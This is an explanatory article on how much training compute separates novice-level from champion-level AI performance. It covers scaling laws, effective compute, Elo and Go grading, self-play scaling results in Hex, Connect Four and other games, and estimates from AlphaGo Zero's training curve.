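# How Much Training Compute Separates a Novice from a Champion

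## What the width of the human range means

The width of the human range measures how much more training computation an AI system needs to match the best human at a skill than to match a novice. Researchers count it in doublings or powers of ten. If a champion-level system takes a thousand times the training computation of a novice-level one, the width is three powers of ten.

A program that learns a game is the plainest case. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Google DeepMind, 2017) presents AlphaGo Zero, a program that starts from random moves and learns the board game Go only by playing against itself. According to the paper, a game from the 19th hour of training already shows the fundamentals, such as which groups of stones will live or die. A game from the 70th hour has several battles running at once and ends in a win by half a point. AlphaGo Zero went on to win 100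 games to 0 against the earlier version of AlphaGo that had defeated a world champion.

At some point in its training, the program played about as well as a person who has just learned the rules, and at a later point it played about as well as the world champion. The width of the human range is the logarithm of the computation used by the later point divided by the computation used by the earlier one.

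### Training compute and scaling laws

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that chips use for decimals. For language models, which learn to predict text, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, use the approximation

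C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The six is roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to correct it. A model with 10 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text therefore takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP.

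An order of magnitude, or OOM, is a factor of ten. It equals about 3.3 doublings, so a thousandfold increase is 3 OOMs or about 10 doublings.

The reason for counting in ratios is the shape of scaling laws. A scaling law is an equation, fitted to a series of models of different sizes, that predicts performance from model size, data or compute. Ho and colleagues start from this one, which other researchers published in 2022:

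L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. E is a floor that no model gets below, and A, B, α and β are constants. Multiplying the parameter count N by ten always divides the second term by the same number, whether the model grows from a million parameters to ten million or from a billion to ten billion. Each further OOM shrinks the remaining error by the same proportion but takes ten times as much compute as the last.

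### Effective compute

Newer algorithms get more out of each FLOP, so comparing the physical compute of a novice-level system from one year with that of a champion-level system from another can be misleading. Effective compute corrects for this by multiplying physical compute by the efficiency of the algorithms relative to a fixed reference year. In an example from Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, one FLOP with 2025 software is worth ten with 2020 software. On that assumption, if a novice-level system took 10²⁰ FLOP in 2020 and a champion-level one took 10²² in 2025, the physical gap would be 2 OOMs and the effective gap would be 3.

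Ho and colleagues estimated the correction from 231 language models. They let effective model size and effective data grow exponentially with publication year, even when N and D stay fixed, and found the growth rates that best fit the models' scores. By their estimate, better algorithms alone doubled effective compute every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. Over three years that comes to 1.3 OOMs, with a range of about 0.8 to 2.2, which is a large uncertainty when the width itself is only a few OOMs.

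One multiplier also may not fit models of every size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits depend on scale: the move from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and data. A multiplier measured on large models would then overstate the gains for the small models near novice level. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, still builds on effective compute, but with the caution that algorithms may reduce the compute needed for existing abilities faster than they make new ones possible.

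*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that the compute developers needed to reach the same capability differed by a factor of up to 61, or 1.8 OOMs. Comparing a novice-level model from one company with a champion-level model from another is therefore a poor way to measure the width of the human range.

### Elo ratings

Games also need a scale for skill. Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physicist and chess master, devised the most common one. Every player has a rating, and the gap between two ratings predicts the result:

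Expected score of A against B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

R_A and R_B are the two ratings, and a draw counts as half a win. If A leads by 400 points, the exponent is −1 and the expected score is 1/1.1, or about 91%, which is equivalent to ten wins for every loss. A 200-point lead gives about 76%, and an 800-point lead gives a hundred wins for every loss.

Only the difference between two players' ratings matters. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would change no prediction, so a Go rating of 3,000 can't be compared with a chess rating of 3,000. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) also notes that the system assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. That assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors, so ratings there can't predict who will win.

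### Two ways to calculate a width

The direct method needs a curve of skill against training compute that covers both ends of the human range:

Width = log₁₀ (compute at champion level / compute at novice level)

A program that reaches novice level at 10¹⁸ FLOP and champion level at 10²¹ has a width of 3 OOMs.

Often nobody has trained a system weak enough or strong enough to mark both ends, or nobody has published its compute. The alternative is to measure how fast skill rises over part of the curve and divide:

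Width = (champion's skill − novice's skill) / slope

The slope is the skill gained per OOM. Jones trained about 200 models to play Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board, and found a slope of about 500 Elo per OOM. If a game had that slope and a gap of 2,000 Elo between novice and champion, the width would be 4 OOMs.

The two formulas give the same width when the curve is a straight line between novice and champion. Jones's curves are straight only in the middle, with a flat stretch at the start, where extra compute brings no improvement over random play, and another at the end, where play is perfect. If the novice is near the lower bend, dividing by the slope gives too small a width. The result is also sensitive to the slope, since halving the slope doubles the width.

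Skill can also be measured in standard deviations instead of Elo. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 1.2 standard deviations of human skill. The estimate is based partly on exam results for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and comes with "huge error bars". In a profession of two million people, the best person is about five standard deviations above the median.

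### Is the human range narrow or wide?

People want to know the width of the human range mainly to estimate how much warning there will be between AI that is as good as a weak human and AI that is better than everyone. Davidson's report calculates the time to cross a gap in capability by dividing the OOMs of effective compute in the gap by the OOMs that developers add each year. The longer version, *Takeoff speeds report*, lists the risks of a fast crossing: less time for clear evidence of danger to appear, less time for safety research on systems that resemble the dangerous ones, and a greater chance that power concentrates because fewer countries and companies would have caught up.

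Before the compute estimates existed, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that the human range is narrow in a 2008 essay, *My Childhood Role Model*. People usually picture intelligence as a line with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. Yudkowsky's line has a mouse, then a chimpanzee, then the village idiot and Einstein almost touching, and it continues a long way to the right. He argued that the two humans have the same brain parts and differ by minor genetic adjustments, while the chimpanzee's brain differs far more from either. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had seen the drawing in 2006 and objected that Einstein should be far off to the right.

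In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017), Scott Alexander explained what the drawing would mean for forecasts. If AI reaches mouse level in 2020 and chimpanzee level in 2030, it might reach the level of an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's the next day. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) cited Go as evidence of such rapid progress. Within two years, programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to playing far better than any human, and AlphaGo Zero had needed only three days of self-play to surpass what people had learned in centuries of study.

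AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, took the opposite view, that the human range is wide. Its *The range of human intelligence* relies mostly on the record of machines in games. Chess ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to 2,800 for a world champion, and programs climbed gradually from beginner to superhuman over about 49 years, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). Go took more than 30 years, by a similar AI Impacts count. The group also cited large differences between people in the same line of work, including a 1957 study of scientific laboratories that found the top researchers were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive.

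AI Impacts was careful not to generalize too far, because most of its cases are board games. Variation between people may also reveal little about how hard it is to build a better mind. Harmful mutations enter the population in every generation and some of them lower ability, so people would differ a great deal even if the underlying design were very hard to improve. Similar anatomy is also weak evidence of similar ability, since runners have nearly identical bodies, but the fastest cover a mile in a quarter of the time that mediocre ones take.

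Alexander looked for a way to reconcile the two pictures. One idea was that the brain evolved for things like moving through trees and can play chess only by clumsy emulation, so weak players are close to the worst possible play. Alexander conceded that driving seems to count against this. It draws on abilities the brain did evolve for, yet self-driving cars in 2017 had been stuck for some time between the worst human drivers and the best. Another idea was that machines are superhuman at some parts of a task and subhuman at others, and average out somewhere in between. Alexander found it surprising that the average would fall within the human range so often.

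Yudkowsky and AI Impacts disagree partly because they measure the range in different units. Yudkowsky uses differences in brain design, while AI Impacts mostly uses calendar time. Calendar time depends on how quickly computers improved, how many people worked on the problem and how much money they had, so forty years in chess could reflect a wide range or a small, slow field. Hours of human practice are another possible measure, but champions also differ from novices in talent, and nobody can isolate the effect of practice by giving the same person ten times as much.

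Compute is easier to work with. Developers can count it and vary it on purpose while they hold the algorithm fixed.

The same Elo gap can span many doublings for one kind of learner and few for another, depending on how much Elo each doubling adds. *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (Grace, 2015) reports that chess programs gained 30 to 60 Elo per doubling of hardware. At that rate, a gap of 2,000 points takes 33 to 67 doublings, or 10 to 20 OOMs. For human brains, Katja Grace of AI Impacts roughly estimated 300 Elo per doubling in size, based on the correlation between brain size and intelligence and a guess at how much intelligence matters in chess. At that rate, the same gap takes about 7 doublings, or 2 OOMs. Neither figure is a width in the sense used here, since the first concerns the hardware that runs a chess program during play and the second concerns brain tissue. Grace also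 called the correlations behind the brain figure problematic.

Brain comparisons tend to produce small estimates of compute gaps. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests by analogy with chimpanzee and human brains that a model three or four times larger might be enough to reach general intelligence. If the training data grew in proportion to the model, a model four times larger would take sixteen times the compute, or 1.2 OOMs more. The supplement is equally open to this falling well short.

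Published estimates of the width range from about 1 OOM to more than 5, and much of the spread comes from differences in method. *How many OOMs of compute span the human range?* (tickybob, 2025) gives an estimate near the low end, 1.5 OOMs, based on a toy model of neuron counts. That figure starts at the median person, so it leaves out the range between a novice and the median. Other estimates start from a true beginner, follow a single training run, or compare many separate models, and each choice changes the estimate.

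## Choosing who counts as a novice and who as a champion

Every estimate of a width requires choosing two human levels, and changing either one can change the estimate several-fold. The lower level might be a person who has just learned the rules, a regular amateur, or the median professional. It might also be the median person after years of practice, but nobody can observe that level directly because most people never study any one skill for that long. The upper level is usually the best living player but can also be the best player ever.

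### Grades in Go

Go is useful for comparing these choices because it has a detailed grading system. Someone who has just learned the game is usually around 30 kyu. Kyu grades count down to 1 kyu as a player improves, and dan grades then count up, from 1 dan to 7 dan for amateurs. One amateur grade is worth about one handicap stone, a free move that the weaker player gets at the start to even out the game. Professionals have a separate scale of nine dan grades, which covers only two or three stones in total.

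Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, used the whole ladder, from 30 kyu to the world's top-ranked player. But 30 kyu is not a firm lower limit. In *Revised European go ratings*, a forum discussion with Uberdude and Pio2001, the organizer of a children's club reported using grades down to 40 kyu and said that a teacher in Berlin went down to 50. Records of true novices are also poor, because until 2021 the European rating system entered everyone weaker than 20 kyu as 20 kyu. According to the European Go Federation's *Rating System Commission* (2020), people who wanted to keep that floor argued that results at this level are too random for a precise rating, and that such players soon improve or give up.

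Other estimates start from a much stronger player. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* puts the gap between an intermediate amateur and the best player in the world at about 2,800 Elo. Davidson was interested in economic value, so the report also uses a starting point just below professional level, where people can begin to get paid, which gives a gap of about 1,400 Elo. In Davidson's figures, this smaller gap takes roughly 0.5–1.5 OOMs of compute to cross, compared with 1–3 for the larger one.

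Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, considered how good people would be at Go if they all trained extensively. He guessed that the median person could reach a few amateur dan, which would leave about 10 stones between an unusually bad player and the best in the world. Nobody has tested this, and the people who do train for years chose to, so they are weak evidence about everyone else. But a developer can train a machine as much as the budget allows, so comparing it with people who have barely started mixes differences in talent with differences in effort. Christiano's range removes most of the difference in effort.

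### Converting grades to Elo

A Go grade is worth more Elo near the top of the scale than near the bottom, because stronger players are more consistent. The European Go Federation reports that a 30-kyu player beats someone one grade stronger almost half the time, while a 5-dan player does so only about 20% of the time. The European Go Database gives each amateur grade 100 points, so 1 dan is 2,100, and spaces the professional grades "provisionally" at 30 points each, from 2,700 to 2,940. These are not Elo points, according to the notes to the online *Elo Win Probability Calculator*, but they can be converted.

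The commission proposed a new formula for winning chances in 2020. Rewritten in Elo, it becomes

Elo gap ≈ 1,042 × ln((3,200 − R_low) / (3,200 − R_high))

where R_low and R_high are the two players' European ratings and ln is the natural logarithm. By this formula, the ten grades from 30 to 20 kyu are worth about 290 Elo, less than the two grades from 5 to 7 dan, which are worth about 350.

The champion also needs a European rating. gennan (2020), in the forum thread *EGF Rating System Commission Report 2020*, put the world champion at about 10 dan on the European scale, or 3,000 points, and perfect play three or four stones higher. With the champion at 3,000, the possible novice levels compare as follows.

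| Lower end | Grade | Grades below champion | Elo below champion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has just learned the rules | 30 kyu | 39 | 3,150 |
| Davidson's intermediate amateur | 11 kyu | 20 | 2,500 |
| Weak player after long practice (Christiano) | 1 kyu | 10 | 1,870 |
| Davidson's "a bit below professional" | 4 dan | 6 | 1,450 |
| Mid-ranking professional | 5 dan professional | 2 | 670 |

From the top row to the bottom row, the gap shrinks about 20-fold in grades but less than 5-fold in Elo. The definition of a novice therefore matters far more when the gap is measured in grades than in Elo.

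Judging by the table, Davidson's ratings seem to come from two scales. The 2,400 for an advanced amateur and the 2,700 for a new professional match the European scale. The 3,800 for the world's best does not match it, since the ninth professional grade is only 2,940 there. That figure is close to those on Go Ratings, a website that ranks professionals and had the South Korean player Shin Jinseo at 3,863 in May 2024. Mixing the scales seems to have made little difference, because the converted gaps of 2,500 and 1,450 are near Davidson's 2,800 and 1,400.

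The conversion from ranks to Elo is rough. With the winning chances that the database used before 2021, the gap starting at 11 kyu grows from 2,500 to about 3,500 Elo, while the gap starting at 4 dan hardly changes. The proposed formula also gives a 5-dan player about a 30% chance of beating someone one grade stronger, but the commission's own text gives 20%. Elo gaps that start from a strong amateur are more trustworthy than gaps that start from a beginner.

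### When the end points move

The playing strength a grade represents changes over time, so an end point defined by grade needs a date. The European ratings had been drifting downward for years, and the federation recalculated them in April 2021. The same forum thread, with posts by jlt and gennan (2020), includes the email announcing the change. In the email's example, the recalculation raised a 1-kyu player's rating from 1,992 to 2,068, so the player could enter tournaments as 1 dan without having played a game.

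Whether the champion is the best living player or the best ever makes little difference in chess. Garry Kasparov's rating peaked at 2851 in 1999 and Magnus Carlsen's at 2882 in 2014, a gap of 31 points in a human range of about 2,000. Ratings from different years come from different groups of players, so even that gap may not reflect a difference in skill.

The test for reaching champion level matters more. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a match in 1997, but AI Impacts dates superhuman chess to 2006, when a program's rating first passed the highest human rating. A single match is a noisy test because the weaker side can come out ahead over a few games. The ratings are also hard to compare, because the program's came from a computer chess association's list and Kasparov's came from games between people.

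### Ranks and standard deviations

Most skills have no grades or win records. For professions, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research measures gaps in rank and in standard deviations (SDs), assuming ability follows a bell curve. In a profession of 2 million people, the two units correspond as follows.

| SDs above the median | Rank | Improvement in rank from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | |
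| 1 | 317,000 | 3-fold |
| 2 | 45,500 | 7-fold |
| 3 | 2,700 | 17-fold |
| 4 | 63 | 43-fold |
| 5 | just above the best person | about 110-fold |

Greenblatt models how AI moves up the ranks of a profession in two ways. In the rank model, each OOM of effective compute improves an AI's rank 20-fold, for example from 1,000th to 50th, at least once the AI is in the top quarter of the profession. In the SD model, each OOM adds about 1.2 SD. Going from the edge of the top quarter to first place takes 4.4 OOMs in the rank model and 3.5 in the SD model. Going from 1,000th place to first takes 2.3 and 1.3 OOMs, respectively. Progress near the top is faster in the SD model because each SD gained there reduces the number of competitors still ahead by a larger factor.

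Greenblatt prefers the SD model overall but suspects that the rank model is more accurate around the best humans, where AI has historically advanced more slowly than the SD model predicts. Beyond the human range, Greenblatt thinks the rank model predicts progress that is too slow. In both models, a tenfold increase in compute also gives three times as many copies of the AI and 1.25 times the speed, so a developer who put all the added compute into quality might need less than these figures suggest.

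The width also depends on which group's median is the starting point. In Greenblatt's example, the median employee of an AI company is 1.5 SD above the median of a field of 2 million, and the company's few best researchers are 4.5 SD above it. Closing that 3 SD gap takes 2.5 OOMs in the SD model, compared with about 3.8 OOMs when starting from the median of the whole field.

The width also depends on the size of the field. The best of 100,000 people is about 4.3 SD above the median, and the best of 20 million, roughly the number of people who play Go, is about 5.3 SD above. Using the larger group adds 0.9 OOM to the width. Greenblatt concedes that the 1.2 SD figure comes partly from exams such as the SAT, whose SDs come from a much broader population than any single profession.

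### Why human and machine ratings don't merge

Programs often get their ratings by playing one another, and those ratings can't be compared directly with human ratings. Elo determines rating differences only between players who are connected by games. If programs never play people, the results don't show how far apart the two groups are.

A few games between the groups can link them, but not reliably. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked human, in a three-game match in May 2017. Grace noted that this didn't prove AlphaGo was the better player, and looked at the October version, which won 89 of 100 games against the May version. Grace reasoned that if the May version would have won more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the October version would win more than half of its games against him.

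That reasoning depends on Elo's assumption that a lead over one opponent carries over to others, which sometimes fails when people play programs. Amateurs have beaten a very strong Go program with strategies that exploited its blind spots but would do little against a competent person. A rating based on games against other programs would not have predicted those losses.

Ratings from self-play can also exaggerate progress. Successive versions of one program play in much the same way, so a small improvement can decide a large share of the games between them. If each of ten new versions beats the one before it 64% of the time, a gap of 100 Elo, the gaps add up to 1,000 Elo. The same ten improvements might raise the program's rating much less against people, who lose for different reasons.

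Handicap stones are a more stable link because they measure how much help the weaker side needs. In the discussion with Uberdude and Pio2001, gennan used a fitted curve to convert DeepMind's ratings into European professional grades. This put the AlphaGo version that beat the champion Lee Sedol at 12 dan professional and AlphaGo Zero at 20. That eight-grade gap is about two and a half stones, yet AlphaGo Zero won all 100 of its games against the earlier version, and even a 99 to 1 score would imply a gap of 800 Elo.

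Actual play offers some evidence that the distance in stones is small. In 2026 Shin Jinseo beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, in a game with a two-stone head start. KataGo had at most 20 seconds per move, so its full strength is probably greater. The result still fits gennan's 2020 estimate that the best programs were about two grades above the world champion.

### Scales without natural intervals

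None of these units has natural intervals, which is a more basic objection to measuring the human range at all. Ten degrees is the same difference in temperature anywhere on a thermometer, but nobody has shown that going from 20 to 10 kyu is as big an improvement in skill as going from 10 kyu to 1 dan. Standard deviations are equal steps only by assumption, because the calculation fits people's ranks to a bell curve.

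Elo is a sounder measure, since a given gap always means the same odds of winning. But a player's odds of winning depend on the rules of the contest as well as on skill. If A beats B in 64% of single games, A leads by 100 Elo. If only best-of-three matches count, A wins about 70% of them and leads by about 150, though neither player's skill has changed. Long games with little luck widen Elo gaps in the same way.

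This objection does not undermine the ratio of compute at two named human levels. That ratio compares the compute of the system that plays evenly with novices to the compute of the system that plays evenly with the champion. The scale only helps to find those two systems, and stretching or squeezing it changes neither compute figure as long as the players stay in the same order. The objection affects the slope method more, because a curve that is straight on one scale can bend on another.

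Comparing widths between domains also requires comparable people at each end. The distance from 30 kyu to the world champion in Go and the distance from the median lawyer to the best one are both valid widths, but the first starts from someone with no experience and the second from someone with years of training. Choosing both ends by rank, among people with similar amounts of practice and in fields of similar size, would make the comparison fairer.

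## Elo gained per doubling of compute in Hex and other small board games

In small board games, the skill scale can run from random moves to perfect play, and neither end point requires human players. Programs also need little compute to learn these games, so one researcher can train hundreds of systems on different amounts of compute and measure how fast Elo rises with compute. The main experiments use AlphaZero, which applied AlphaGo Zero's self-play method to several games.

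### How self-play training works

AlphaZero trains a neural network that takes in a board position and outputs a policy, which gives a probability for each legal move, and a value, which predicts the result on a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win). At first both are random guesses. Training then repeats four steps.

1. From the current position, the program runs a fixed number of simulations, each of which follows a line of possible moves. At each branch it takes the move with the highest score, where score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n). Q is the average value of the positions reached so far through that move, P is the policy's probability for the move, N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, n is the number that chose this move, and c is a constant. Promising moves get more visits, but so do moves the search has hardly tried.
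2. The program plays a move, usually one that the search visited often.
3. It plays both sides until the game ends, and stores each position with its visit counts and the final result.
4. It adjusts the network so that the value moves toward the actual result and the policy moves toward the visit counts.

The search usually finds better moves than the policy does alone, so training the policy to copy the search improves it, and the better network makes the next search stronger.

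After training, the value matters more than the policy. Neumann and Gros (2024) explain in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* that replacing the trained value with random numbers would make the program play almost at random, while replacing the policy with equal probabilities would only weaken it somewhat.

### The Hex experiment

Jones chose Hex because its rules are simple and the board can be any size. Jones trained roughly 200 networks, from a single neuron to 8 layers of 1,024 neurons, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. Each snapshot played 1,024 games against every other snapshot on the same board size, moving first in half of them, for about 700 million games in total. The training took about 500 hours on consumer graphics cards.

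To anchor the ratings, Jones also had the best snapshots play MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, and they broke even. Jones set MoHex's rating at 0, so every weaker player has a negative rating.

The next step was to find the compute frontier for each board size, meaning the highest rating any snapshot reached with a given amount of training compute. One equation describes the climb between the flat stretches at random and perfect play on all seven boards:

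Elo = 510 × log₁₀(C) − 430 × b − 4,400

C is the training compute in FLOP and b is the length of the board's side. The rating can't fall below that of random play, which is 570 − 270 × b, or rise above 0.

Between random and perfect play in Hex, Elo rises by 510 for each tenfold increase in training compute, which Jones rounds to 500, or about 150 per doubling. Each step up in board size lowers Elo by 430 at the same compute, so reaching perfect play takes 7 times as much compute (430/510 = 0.84 orders of magnitude).

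| Board | Elo from random to perfect play | FLOP where improvement starts | FLOP for perfect play | Width in OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 240 | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 0.5 |
| 5×5 | 780 | 2 × 10¹¹ | 7 × 10¹² | 1.5 |
| 7×7 | 1,320 | 9 × 10¹¹ | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 2.6 |
| 9×9 | 1,860 | 4 × 10¹² | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 3.6 |

On the 9×9 board, the whole distance is 3.6 orders of magnitude of compute, or about 12 doublings. The equation has sharp corners where the real curves bend gradually, so the true distance is probably somewhat longer.

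In the paper's text, the gap between random and perfect play grows by 500 Elo with each step in board size, but in the fitted equation it grows by 270. At 500 per step, the gap on 9×9 would be more than 3,000 Elo, or about 6 OOMs of compute. The equation is almost certainly right, because Jones's plots of the frontiers go down only to about −2,000 Elo. The text also says that the compute needed before play starts to improve rises 4-fold per step, while the equation implies 2-fold. A bug in the calculation of one tree search constant probably affected the results too, so the slope may not be exact.

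Ratings rose smoothly with compute. Jones had wondered whether they would jump at some point, as they might if a network suddenly acquired a key insight. Fits to the small boards also predicted the frontiers on larger ones, and the prediction error shrank exponentially as the fits included more boards.

### Twice the compute, two wins in three

Jones summarizes the slope by saying that a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two games in three. The fitted slope gives a slightly higher win rate, 71%.

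The rule matches a toy model that Paul Christiano pointed out. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. If one player draws 200 numbers and the other draws 100, each of the 300 is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins two-thirds of the time. A player with compute A beats a player with compute B with probability A/(A + B). The Elo formula gives the same probability for a lead of 400 × log₁₀(A/B) points, so in the toy model each tenfold increase in compute adds 400 Elo and each doubling adds about 120.

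Jones speculated that a Hex network might hold a pool of strategies proportional in size to its compute, and that the player who picks the better strategy wins. The only evidence is that this model's win rate is similar to the one observed in Hex, and Jones calls the match serendipity.

The toy model is still a useful baseline. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Agents Slow Down* that making many independent attempts at a task and keeping the best one gains 400 Elo per tenfold increase in compute, whatever the distribution of scores. Hex training gains more than that, which means that compute helps more than repeated attempts would. Some of the coding agents that Liu and colleagues tested also started above 400, but in the pooled results all of them had fallen below it by the largest budgets, near 100 million tokens.

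### Trading training compute for test-time compute

A program can also improve by searching more when it plays. The ratings above all come from searches of 64 positions per move. On the 9×9 board, Jones varied the search from 1 position to 512 and found that ten times more training compute could replace about 15 times more test-time compute at the same rating, until the search was down to a single position. The fitted formula is

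log₁₀(test) = −1.2 × log₁₀(train) + 0.004 × Elo + 29

with both amounts in FLOP. Jones had expected test-time compute to be much cheaper than training compute, and offered an explanation for why one substitutes for the other so easily: a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to prepare the network for all of them.

Rearranged, the formula gives roughly 250 Elo per tenfold increase in test-time compute and 300 per tenfold increase in training compute. The second figure is well below 510, probably because larger networks on the frontier also use more compute for each of their 64 positions, so part of the 510 comes from extra test-time compute.

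A width is therefore hard to interpret unless the novice-level and champion-level systems get the same test-time compute, or at least a stated amount. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports that its 6.3-million-parameter network was rated 1,658 without search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, a gain of almost 1,600 Elo with no extra training.

Language models have a similar trade-off. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) found that if a model will make several attempts at each question, the best use of a fixed total amount of compute is to train a smaller model on more text than the usual rules recommend.

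### Connect Four, Pentago and other games

The Elo gained per doubling of compute in Hex does not carry over to other small games. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero on Connect Four and Pentago. In Pentago, players place marbles on a 6×6 board, rotate a quarter of it after each move and try to line up five. They repeated each training run six times and rated 1,326 agents in Connect Four and 714 in Pentago.

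A player's strength here is 10^(Elo/400), and the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If Elo rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, strength grows as a power of compute, and the exponent is the Elo gained per tenfold increase in compute divided by 400. Both games had an exponent of 0.55, or 220 Elo per tenfold increase. The exponent was 0.37 in Oware, a game of moving and capturing seeds, but the largest networks there failed to train properly.

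Two single-player video games gave similar slopes. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) ran every agent on the same levels in Starpilot and Craftax and counted the higher score on a level as a win. Straight lines fitted to runs of up to 10¹⁷ FLOP overestimated ratings at 10¹⁹ FLOP by about 80 Elo in both games.

| Game | Elo per OOM | Elo per doubling | Win rate with twice the compute |
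|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | 510 | 154 | 71% |
| Toy model | 400 | 120 | 67% |
| Starpilot | 241 | 73 | 60% |
| Craftax | 224 | 67 | 60% |
| Connect Four and Pentago | 220 | 66 | 59% |
| Oware | 148 | 45 | 56% |

The 2,000-Elo gap corresponds to 4 orders of magnitude of training compute at the Hex slope and 9 at the Connect Four slope. Using another game's slope can therefore more than double the estimated compute range in orders of magnitude.

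Neumann and Gros could not say why Elo rises so much more steeply in Hex than in the games they tested. The cause may be the game itself or the shape of the networks, since the Hex networks grew in both depth and width and theirs grew only in width. They also left most training settings untuned and warned that tuning could change the exponents. The choice of opponents does not seem to matter much. When they rated Connect Four agents only against versions of a perfect solver weakened by different amounts, Elo rose with network size at almost the same rate.

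Network size also affects how much compute separates a novice from a champion. In both games, the best network size grows roughly as C^0.6, where C is the training compute budget. Neumann and Gros calculated that if the same rule held for Go, AlphaGo Zero's network was up to 100 times too small for its budget. A badly sized network needs more compute to reach a given level, so its compute figure can overstate how much the level requires.

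### Why the curves are straight

In their later paper, Neumann and Gros looked for the source of these power laws. They started from Zipf's law, the observation that the second most common word in a language appears about half as often as the first, the third about a third as often, and so on. Positions in AlphaZero's self-play games follow nearly the same pattern. Every game begins from the same position and each move multiplies the possibilities, so a few early positions come up very often and a huge number of later ones almost never do, even when the moves are random.

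A 2023 theory of how language models scale assumes that a network learns separate pieces of skill, starting with the ones it needs most often. A network ten times larger learns ten times as many pieces, but the additional ones are needed less often, so each tenfold increase in size cuts the remaining error by the same factor.

AlphaZero partly fits this theory. Neumann and Gros found that Connect Four agents predict the result best in the most common positions, even though these are mostly openings, which take a conventional solver the longest to work out. They also varied how randomly the agents chose moves, which changed how often each position came up. The scaling exponent changed too, even though the agents were just as likely to pick the best move in a given position. The relationship between the exponent and the position frequencies was not the simple one the theory predicts, and nobody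 has yet derived an Elo slope from those frequencies.

Checkers and Oware are exceptions to the pattern. Players in both games remove pieces until few are left, so many games pass through the same small set of endings. Large Oware networks got better at these endings and worse at openings, which matter more, and beyond a certain size their Elo fell. Neumann and Gros think the shift from openings to endings caused the drop in Elo. A slope measured on small networks would not have shown this drop.

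### Perfect play and missing humans

Perfect play sets an upper limit on Elo in these games. The largest Connect Four agents came within 10 Elo of the solver, so more compute could add almost nothing. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) proved in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that on any measure with an upper limit, developers with modest budgets eventually catch up with those whose compute grows exponentially faster. They count game performance among the measures without a limit, which is reasonable for Go or chess at present, but performance does have a limit in a game simple enough for a program to play perfectly.

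The other problem is that none of these scales includes human players. The 3.6 OOMs on 9×9 Hex run from random to perfect play. A person who has just learned the rules presumably beats a random player, and no human can do better than perfect play, so the human range must fit inside those 3.6 OOMs. It could take up most of that distance or only a small part.

Even this upper limit applies only to a small board and to AlphaZero with a 64-position search. It grows by about 0.5 OOMs per board size and would reach 5.8 OOMs on a 13×13 board if the trend continued. Programs did not surpass people on larger boards until 2020, later than on smaller ones. Jones published the trained models, so a few hundred games between them and people of known strength could show where human levels fall on the curve.

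## The width of the human range in Go

Developers of Go programs have published ratings from throughout training, which can be combined with Go's human grades to work through a full estimate. Even so, published figures for how much more training compute it takes to match the world's best player than an intermediate amateur differ widely, from about 6 times as much by one reading of the evidence to about 400,000 times as much by another.

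### AlphaGo Zero's training curve

The steepest estimates come from AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 self-play program. Silver and Hassabis explained in *AlphaGo Zero* (2017) that DeepMind wanted a program that could learn without human examples because expert knowledge can be costly, unreliable or unavailable.

The paper that introduced AlphaGo Zero plots the program's Elo rating against hours of training, starting from random play. The rating climbs steeply and then flattens. Greenblatt of Redwood Research read it as about 2,400 at hour 15, roughly the level of the 1,000th best human, and about 4,000 at hour 40, somewhat better than the best human. In *Building AlphaGo from scratch*, a 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, the AI researcher Eric Jang said that the program spent roughly its first 30 hours catching up with a network trained on existing games. A larger version that trained for longer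 finished at 5,185, more than 1,500 points above the best human, according to *Truth from Zero* (2017).

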